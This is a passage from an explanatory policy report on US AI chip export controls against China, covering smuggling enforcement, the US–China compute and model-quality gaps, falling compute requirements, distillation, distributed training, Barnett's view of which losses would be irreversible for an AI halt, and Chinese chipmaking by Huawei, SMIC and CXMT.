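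The agency also depends on help from other governments. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers that officials suspected of violating export controls, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Malaysia had introduced a permit requirement for American AI chips the year before, under US pressure. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth about 200 times as much as this shipment.

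In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people to report violations. An informant whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. On a fine as large as Seagate's $300 million, the reward would be $30 million to $90 million. The bill would also protect informants from retaliation. It still needed House approval.

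The bill is modeled on a Securities and Exchange Commission program that has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2011. The approach suits chip smuggling because a large shipment requires help from salespeople, accountants and warehouse staff, who may notice that something is wrong. But BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of every credible report, and the bill provides no new funds. Fines would pay for the rewards and running the program, with the rest going to the Treasury, so BIS could receive many more leads without gaining any investigators to pursue them.

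### The gap in compute

Despite the leakage, American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. Epoch AI's customs-based count of where chips have gone since 2022 implies a sevenfold gap. King compares ownership instead of location and projects that the United States will own more than 20 times as much computing power as China in 2026.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, expects the United States to have about six times as much compute as China in 2027 if current trends continue, including what Chinese companies can rent in China's total. If the US government effectively stopped smuggling and unlicensed renting and ended H200 sales, the United States would have twelve times as much. That fits ChinaTalk's finding that leakage supplies around half of China's compute, since losing half would double the ratio. In another scenario, the United States lets Chinese companies rent from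 the biggest American cloud providers, and its lead falls from a peak of seven times China's compute in 2027 to between three and five times by 2030.

### How far behind are the models?

The gap between the models is much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it with an index that combines many tests of AI ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the release of its weights and the date a publicly available proprietary model first scored as well. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 no other open-weight model had beaten Kimi's score, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

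By the same measure, China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. These releases are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the leading Chinese developers are falling further behind.

Other estimates are longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag between the best open and closed models at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete, and cites Epoch AI's average of four months. These figures cover open models from every country, though the leading ones are Chinese. In November 2026, American senators cited estimates of six to nine months for China specifically. The Tom's Hardware headline for Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives nine months as the upper end.

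One reason for the disagreement is that public releases don't show what developers have in private. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. If an American developer tested a model internally for three months before release, and the public lag was three months, the real lag would be six months. A Chinese developer may hold models back too, but probably for less time if it is trying to catch up.

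Test scores can also make a model look more useful than it is. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the attention it received. But they consider Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. If they are right, the gap in practical usefulness has narrowed more than the test scores suggest.

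### What Chinese developers say limits them

In a 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said that money had never been a problem for his company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies have also called chips their main constraint, according to June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. The testimony argues for strict controls, and Chinese executives who want to buy Nvidia's chips have reasons to emphasize the shortage. But the executives have said this for years, even though it makes their companies look weaker to investors.

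Chinese developers' behavior supports the same conclusion. CNAS counted 22 notable models that were developed entirely in China by early 2025 and whose hardware was known. Only two of them were trained on Chinese chips. Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to financing documents that Grunewald cites, though the company disputes them. If the documents are right, Moonshot, which developed the best Chinese model of late 2026, was relying partly on computing that got past the controls.

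The chip shortage seems to affect running models more than training them. After releasing R1, DeepSeek restricted access to its paid service, probably because it lacked the chips to meet demand, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). A senior executive at Tencent's cloud business warned that a lack of advanced chips could raise the cost of inference and slow AI adoption. The same article cites reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips were unused, many of them in badly run data centers belonging to state-owned companies, so the country's best developers can be short of chips even while many sit idle.

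### Would Chinese developers have led without the controls?

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in compute. AI Frontiers argues that controls on chipmaking machines, which stop China from making more chips, have had the clearest effect. Critics point to the small gap in model quality. *The Cipher Brief*, a national security publication, concludes that the controls it describes bought time but also pushed Chinese companies to become self-reliant. These positions are compatible, because the controls could have greatly reduced China's computing power without much effect on the quality of its best models.

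Model quality does not closely track compute. If the world's stock of AI compute doubles every nine months, as Epoch AI's figures for new chips suggest, a sevenfold gap equals about two years of growth. Yet the best Chinese models are only a few months behind. One explanation is that a developer can put a large share of its chips into one important training run, leaving fewer for customers and experiments. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from American models' answers, which reduces the compute they need.

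Plentiful chips don't guarantee a leading model either. Amazon is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, but its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out in December 2026. That was almost three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro had been at its release.

The strongest claim for the controls, that Chinese developers would have taken the lead without them, is plausible because companies that come within three months of the frontier with a fraction of the compute might have done better with more. But American developers were ahead before the controls began. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first general restrictions, and no Chinese company had anything comparable. Chinese developers would also have had trouble paying for as many chips as their American rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics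 of AI*, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although a shortage of chips may be part of the reason.

The controls may also have been too weak for long enough that their full effect hasn't appeared yet. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese customers legally bought about 116,000 H800s, Nvidia's modified H100s, before BIS restricted them. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 H800s. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts how R1's success in January 2025 changed many people's view of the AI race, but that success is weak evidence of how well a strict control would have worked.

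### Why the evidence can't settle it

Comparing Chinese AI before and after the first controls in October 2022 would not isolate their effect, because too much else changed. BIS revised the controls every year, Chinese companies stockpiled chips before new restrictions, and the Chinese government supported its own chip industry throughout. Demand for AI chips also rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a few weeks after the first controls. No other country is similar enough to China to show what would have happened without them.

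Researchers don't know how much computing power the controls have kept from China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing power as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers have verified. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese customers, and none would say.

Better records would narrow the uncertainty. If cloud companies had to identify their customers and report how many chip-hours they sold to Chinese-owned ones, the government would know how much computing China rents. Location checks would help separate smuggled chips from those that are merely hard to find. Knowing how much compute went into each leading Chinese model, and which chips supplied it, would show whether developers had stayed close to their US rivals by using less compute or by getting around the controls.

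The remote-access rule may be the best test so far. If Chinese companies lose most of their rented chips after the February 2027 licensing deadline, and their models fall further behind over the next year or two, the case that the controls slow Chinese AI will be much stronger. If the lag stays at about three months, the case will be weaker, unless legal H200 sales or more smuggling have replaced the lost compute.

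## Does the lever weaken as AI needs less computing?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips had become cheaper, and developers had learned to get the same result from fewer operations. Researchers call this saving algorithmic efficiency, although some of it comes from better training data.

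Export controls and compute thresholds limit operations. If developers get more ability from each operation, the same limit allows more capable models every year.

### How fast the requirement falls

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. The effect compounds:

compute needed later = original compute ÷ (yearly improvement)^years

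Suppose a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which would occupy about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. At the low rate, with the compute required falling threefold each year, a developer could match the model two years later with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3,600 H100s for the same period. At the high rate, sixtyfold each year, the developer would need 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, or nine H100s. A regulator has a fair chance of noticing 3,600 chips, which draw about 4.5 megawatts, but nine would fit in two ordinary servers.

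The low estimate comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, and covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The high estimate comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes some of the gains from later training. Scher measured how quickly anyone matched an existing model with less compute. Followers know that the goal is reachable and can learn from the leader's outputs, so they may improve faster than the leader.

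Scher forecast that the compute needed to reach a given test score would fall 20-fold over the next year, less than the sixtyfold figure, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold. To estimate past declines, he took a series of scores and, for each one, drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The slopes ran from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a weighted average of 57-fold and a median of 16-fold, and some rested on only two or three models. A commenter who called the method unreliable still predicted a fall of about 13-fold for one score, which Scher also thought likely.

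With so few models, one unusual pair can produce an implausible rate of improvement, a problem that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns about. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or 244 million-fold, in a year. The difference probably comes more from how the two companies used their compute than from a month of scientific progress.

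Algorithmic innovations may bring larger efficiency gains to developers with more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations saved little compute, except for the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grew with the size of the training run. They extrapolate that all the innovations together made training about 3,360 times more efficient at the scale of 2023's notable models, but only about 20 times more efficient at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The smaller gain is less than the improvement in hardware over the decade.

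Their largest experiments used around 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result for large models depends on extending a trend far beyond the scale they tested. If the trend holds, developers with few chips have gained much less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates the gain at only 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed.

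Anson Ho, who has produced several of these estimates, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that his best guess is a tenfold fall in the computing needed each year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. At tenfold, the example model would need about 325 H100s after two years. That is a plausible middle figure, but the evidence can't rule out one ten times higher or lower.

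### Prices fall for other reasons too

The cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

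The price of running a finished model reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers as well as better algorithms. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a new level of performance appears, by 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium for it.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms by looking only at open models, where competition keeps margins low, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain of about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. This figure still measures how efficiently models run, which can improve while training gets more expensive. For example, a developer can train a small model on far more data than usual so that it costs less to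 run. So a 13-fold fall in price doesn't mean a regulator should expect training runs for models of the same quality to shrink 13-fold.

### The leaders get more efficient as well

The usual reply to worries about efficiency is that efficiency also helps whoever has the most chips. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an "access effect," where more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a "performance effect," where each developer gets more from the same budget. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares efficiency gains to giving everyone more hardware. A company with seven times as many chips as its rival still has seven times the "effective compute," meaning compute multiplied by efficiency.

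Efficiency gains do shorten the time the rival needs to catch up. With growth in compute alone, a sevenfold gap amounts to about two years. If efficiency also triples each year, the gap shrinks to just under a year, and if it improves tenfold each year, to about seven months. This may partly explain why the best Chinese models are only a few months behind despite China's much smaller stock of chips.

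The calculation assumes that both sides know the same methods. In practice the leaders keep some of theirs secret, and they may gain more from the public ones if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale. A lead can also lose its value. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, as Pilz and colleagues point out, so a company with a thousand times more compute would gain almost nothing on that task. The same may be true of dangerous abilities, since a model that can already guide someone through building a weapon is dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere.

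Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, makes a commercial version of the reply: open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because frontier models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of ability. That may reassure investors, but it doesn't prevent people from misusing older abilities.

### Two aims for a limit on compute

A government might limit compute to slow the most advanced developer. Rising efficiency would shorten the delay but not eliminate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. This table shows how long it takes to increase effective compute 100-fold for a developer that keeps growing at that rate and for one that has to stay at its present level.

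| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute frozen | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 60-fold | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 0.3 years |

If efficiency improves on its own, a freeze delays the developer by two and a half years at the lowest rate of improvement and by about four months at the highest. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that many improvements appear only in large experiments. If so, a freeze would also slow the search for new methods, and the delay would be longer than the table shows.

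A government might instead want to keep one dangerous ability rare. The leader's performance is then irrelevant, and the limit on computing has to keep falling as training gets more efficient, whereas the computer export limits of the 1990s kept rising. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP needs less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about two years. If it improves 60-fold a year, this takes seven months. Within a few years, a limit low enough to contain the ability would cover university departments and small companies.

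*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring has to cover a lot of compute from the start or keep expanding. If the trend continued, there would eventually be nothing left to monitor. A run that needs 32,500 H100s would need only one after nine and a half years at the low rate, or two and a half at the high rate. No one knows whether the trend could continue that far.

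Keeping an AI ability from spreading for a few years can still be worthwhile. The largest developers will probably find it first, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments use the time before it spreads to prepare. For example, an advanced model could find and help fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where defense may be much harder than attack.

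### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student needs much less compute to reach a similar level of performance. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the original training compute.

Distillation trains a student model on the answers of a teacher model, which someone still had to train with a lot of compute. The student can cheaply come close to the best existing model, but distillation gives it no obvious way to go further. The need for large compute therefore moves to another company, often in another country. This weakens a policy of denying chips to a rival, because the rival can get some of the benefit of American chips by buying answers from an American model, at prices that fall every year.

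It is unclear how much distillation matters today. In February 2026 Epoch AI suggested that it could help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, but didn't attribute all of China's progress to it. Some estimates of efficiency remain very high even after researchers try to exclude distilled models. Part of the difficulty is that developers normally report the compute for the student model alone.

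### Downloading the finished model

People who download an open-weight model need no compute to train it. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. Four Nvidia B300 chips or eight H200s have enough memory to hold that.

Smaller models need less computing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. A hobbyist therefore waits about a year for test scores close to today's best, while someone with a server waits two or three months, going by the lags Raschka measured.

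*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on their own computers, where no cloud company can see what they do. Gomes argues that restricting open models would push users toward unmonitored services and leave poorer countries more dependent on foreign ones. He would rather build safeguards into the hardware, but that wouldn't help with the consumer graphics cards people already own.

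But downloading a model does not give a country the means to train the next one. Gomes points out that the cost of running models has fallen much more than the cost of training them. A country that relies on open weights has to wait for someone with a large data center to release new models. Hardware controls can affect how soon that happens, though they can't recall models already released.

### Training over distant sites

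The chips used to train a model normally sit close together because they constantly exchange data. Newer training methods greatly reduce this exchange by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with those from other sites.

Frontier companies and small groups continue to publish such methods, according to Barnett. In March 2026, one group described training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, among participants who did not have to trust one another. The model was less than a fifth the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model from 2024, so the demonstration is still far from the frontier.

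Spreading a training run over many sites moves the work to places that a regulator may not be watching, though the total amount of computing stays the same. To stay below the American remote-access rule's limit of about 760 H100s per data center or linked group, a Chinese company would have to spread a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 47 separate sites with 700 H100s each for 90 days, and arranging that many without attracting attention would be hard. If efficiency improved threefold a year, six sites would be enough for an equivalent run two years later. Efficiency gains and distributed training therefore threaten the rule more together than either does alone.

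Barnett writes that governments could respond by limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for traffic from a distributed run. A skilled developer might disguise that traffic, and a lower monitoring threshold would bring many more harmless owners under the rules.

### Letting the model work longer

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer before it replies. According to an estimate that Epoch AI cites, early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. However, they used more computing on every question.

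Letting a model reason longer before it answers moves compute from training to inference. This can weaken a threshold that counts only training compute, since a model below the limit may then perform like one above it. Training compute has already become a less reliable guide to ability. OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

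A government that controls chips still has some influence over how many long tasks a developer can run, but it may need a better way to measure capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity for "agentic" inference, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The main American chip measure covers only operations per second, so an official relying on it would have missed much of the increase.

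If a few chips could produce something dangerous by working on a single difficult question for a week, no limit on large data centers would prevent it. Barnett thinks monitoring might still be enough if dangerous results required a large cluster, but nobody can say in advance which case will apply.

### Which losses are permanent?

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors halting the development of more advanced AI. In his paper, he asks what could leave governments unable to halt it even if they wanted to. He assumes an international agreement that bans training above a compute limit and puts large clusters under inspection. He identifies 15 ways such a system could become harder or impossible to run, and judges how easily governments could undo each.

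| Barnett's judgment | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI methods and inference scaling; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of a dangerous model that can run and copy itself without people |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
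| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspection; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

The pattern follows from the copy problem. Governments can change a law or repair a monitoring system, but they can't make researchers forget an algorithm or prove that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier in the run. A government that had deleted a model might be unable to convince a rival that it had done so.

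His ratings are informed judgments, and some are open to dispute. Knowledge of an algorithm may be permanent but not equally useful to everyone. If the best methods help only at large scale, a government that still controlled chips would keep some control over the use of those methods. Untracked chips also matter less as newer ones outnumber them, although Barnett worries that there could still be enough of them for a dangerous run.

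Barnett expects that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would have to restrict research into more efficient training as well as hardware. He is probably right that limits on hardware could not hold for long by themselves. Restricting research would be much more intrusive than counting chips, because governments would have to decide which research to forbid and check that other countries were not doing it in secret, perhaps by interviewing scientists.

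Barnett recommends acting early because there is no clear point of no return. His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" adds to the uncertainty because it includes any system that could substantially help build a directly harmful one, and AI companies already say their models speed up their research. Barnett treats existing models as safe enough to keep running, but someone applying his definition strictly might disagree.

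### Is training really easier to restrain than use?

Barnett's plan depends on the claim that governments can restrain training far more easily than inference. He writes that a frontier model might take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. An inspector looking for a training run has a short list of buildings to check, but if the weights are public, finding the people who use the model would mean checking almost every server room in the world.

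The claim is strongest for weights that someone has released or stolen. While a developer keeps its weights private, a government can order it to stop serving the model. Barnett objects that other countries could not verify that the developer had stopped using the model in private. That matters a great deal for a treaty, but less for a government dealing with a company under its own laws.

The number of copies a harm requires also matters. One copy may be enough to help design a pathogen, but automating AI research would probably take a huge number. Barnett fears such automation because it could produce new algorithms without any large training run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems as a workforce whose size depends on the chips available to run them. With a fixed stock of chips and human researchers, AI progress accelerated by itself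 in 49 percent of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this share is not a probability. In 80 percent of the simulations, efficiency constrained that acceleration more tightly than the share of research tasks that AI could perform. A developer building such a workforce would need a large data center, so a regulator watching for big training runs would already be monitoring the right kind of facility.

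Restraining training is also harder than the number of chips suggests when the developer already owns a large data center, because the regulator has to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary work there. Heavy use of reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart.

Barnett's distinction between training and running a model weakens further as the model ages. If the computing needed to match a model falls threefold a year, matching a two-year-old frontier model still takes thousands of chips, far more than running it does. If it falls 60-fold a year, the highest estimate, training takes nine H100s for 90 days, about as many chips as it takes to hold one of today's largest open models in memory. A government would then have less than two years in which restraining the training of a given model is much easier than restraining its use.

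## How long will advanced chipmaking stay concentrated?

Controls on AI chips also become less effective if the countries they target learn to make their own. China is trying harder than any other country. Huawei designs China's best AI chips, SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) manufactures them, and CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is starting to produce the advanced memory they need. All three companies trail their foreign rivals.

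### Huawei's designs

Huawei's main AI chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, about half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware rates one version of the chip higher, between the H100 and the H200. But it warns that nobody can verify one of Huawei's favorable comparisons, because Nvidia's chips of that generation have no built-in support for 4-bit arithmetic.

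Huawei planned four new AI chips by 2028, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025). Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of the next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. The 960 goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the 960 doubles the 950's performance as planned, it will match Nvidia's H100 five years after the H100 appeared. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

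Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard cabinet, but Tom's Hardware reports that it draws almost four times as much power as Nvidia's equivalent. A new system links up to 8,192 chips. Chips at opposite ends of it communicate through shared and possibly congested connections, so its performance will depend heavily on software, another of Huawei's weaknesses. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete the run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

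### SMIC's factories

In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip and found that SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6 process from 2020. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, is twice as dense as N+3. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing a layer several times with older machines, which raises costs and creates more opportunities for mistakes.

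Mistakes matter more for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger. If faults occur at random across a wafer, the yield (the share of chips that work) falls exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−faults per square millimeter × area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with a yield of 70 percent. At the same fault rate, an 800-square-millimeter chip would have a yield of 12 percent. Huawei's previous AI chip, the Ascend 910C, joined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimeters each, and the 950 joins two of about 400. At that fault rate, the smaller pieces would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent, which is probably why Huawei shrank them.

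The 70 percent is an assumption, since SMIC doesn't publish its yields. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of about 40 percent for Huawei's AI chips, double the figure of a year earlier. In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* predicted that low yields would make N+3 unsuitable for such chips. But according to Epoch AI, SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, and one version was already in mass production by then. TechInsights may still be right that the process makes little commercial sense, but a government that wants the chips badly enough can pay for the defective ones.

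Analysts disagree about whether SMIC has enough capacity. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's advanced lines could process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. But *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes limited capacity as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. The two accounts are compatible if Huawei gets most of what it needs and smaller designers compete for the remaining capacity.

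### CXMT's memory

CXMT was due to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced form of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), by the end of 2026. Only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report described in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT would have to process 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to get the same number of working chips. In tests, its HBM3E also performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation of HBM.

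The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes even small-scale production more hopefully, as a milestone that could ease a key constraint on Chinese AI chips. CXMT is already the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary DRAM, so it has the factories and staff to expand. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis forecasts that the company will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 two years later.

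For now, Chinese chip designers can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Some have bought foreign HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price, according to Reuters' sources. In September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose.

### A Chinese EUV machine

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype EUV light source. It produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML needed about 250 watts for volume production. The company says 90 percent of the prototype's parts are Chinese and promises a commercial version in three to five years. A complete machine would also need extremely smooth mirrors and a way to position wafers very precisely.

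Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in South Korea, suspects that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. State-backed projects also need to show results to attract more funding.

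Some evidence supports a shorter timetable. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a full prototype EUV machine that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took about 13 years to get from its first prototypes to volume production, and the same pace would bring China to that point around 2038. China could move faster because it knows the technology works and has hired former ASML engineers, but it has to replace many of ASML's suppliers.

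China has made more progress with immersion lithography, the older technology that SMIC uses. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese companies began producing their own immersion machines in 2026 for limited commercial use. These machines would not take SMIC to the leading edge, but reliable ones would help it keep making its current chips even if the MATCH Act or a similar measure cut off foreign machines and spare parts.

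### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

A company's yearly output of computing power is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 give:

| | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as powerful, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's assumptions most favorable to Huawei raise that figure only to 6 percent. Tom's Hardware suggests that one version of Huawei's Ascend chip performs roughly as well as Nvidia's H100. If every Ascend chip did, the figure would be 6.5 percent.

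Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, while American suppliers include Google as well as Nvidia. In a single quarter of 2026, Google shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year.

Even Huawei's 880,000 overstates what China can make on its own. This table divides the chips by the kind of memory they use. The totals in the last column are calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

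| Chip | Memory | Number made in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than 40 percent of the computing power comes from chips with foreign memory. Many of the 910Cs also contain processors made by TSMC, because Huawei violated the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. The smuggling figures are very uncertain because they are based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

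HBM is therefore what limits Huawei's output. Huawei's use of slower memory in half of this year's chips is further evidence of the shortage. The 950PR can process a user's prompt reasonably well, but its slow memory makes it less suited to writing the answer.

Memory should become less of a constraint on Huawei as CXMT expands. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from about three times Huawei's to nine times. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for inference, Huawei's output would be about 3 percent of Nvidia's.

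More smuggling would narrow Huawei's gap with Nvidia but not close it. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies supplied to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Chinese memory production grows very rapidly, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

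Huawei's own forecasts are bolder. By 2031, it expects to match the performance of 1.4-nanometer chips, which TSMC plans to produce around 2029, according to Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026). It plans to stack layers of processor circuits, which packs more transistors into the same area without EUV. A phone chip already uses this method, but Huawei does not plan to use it in an AI chip until 2030. Large chips are much harder to stack, because a fault in either layer can ruin the pair. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half the stacks of two phone chips would work, but only about 1 percent of the stacks of two 800-square-millimeter chips. Stacking also traps heat, and AI chips produce far more heat than phone chips.

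### Do the controls create their own competition?

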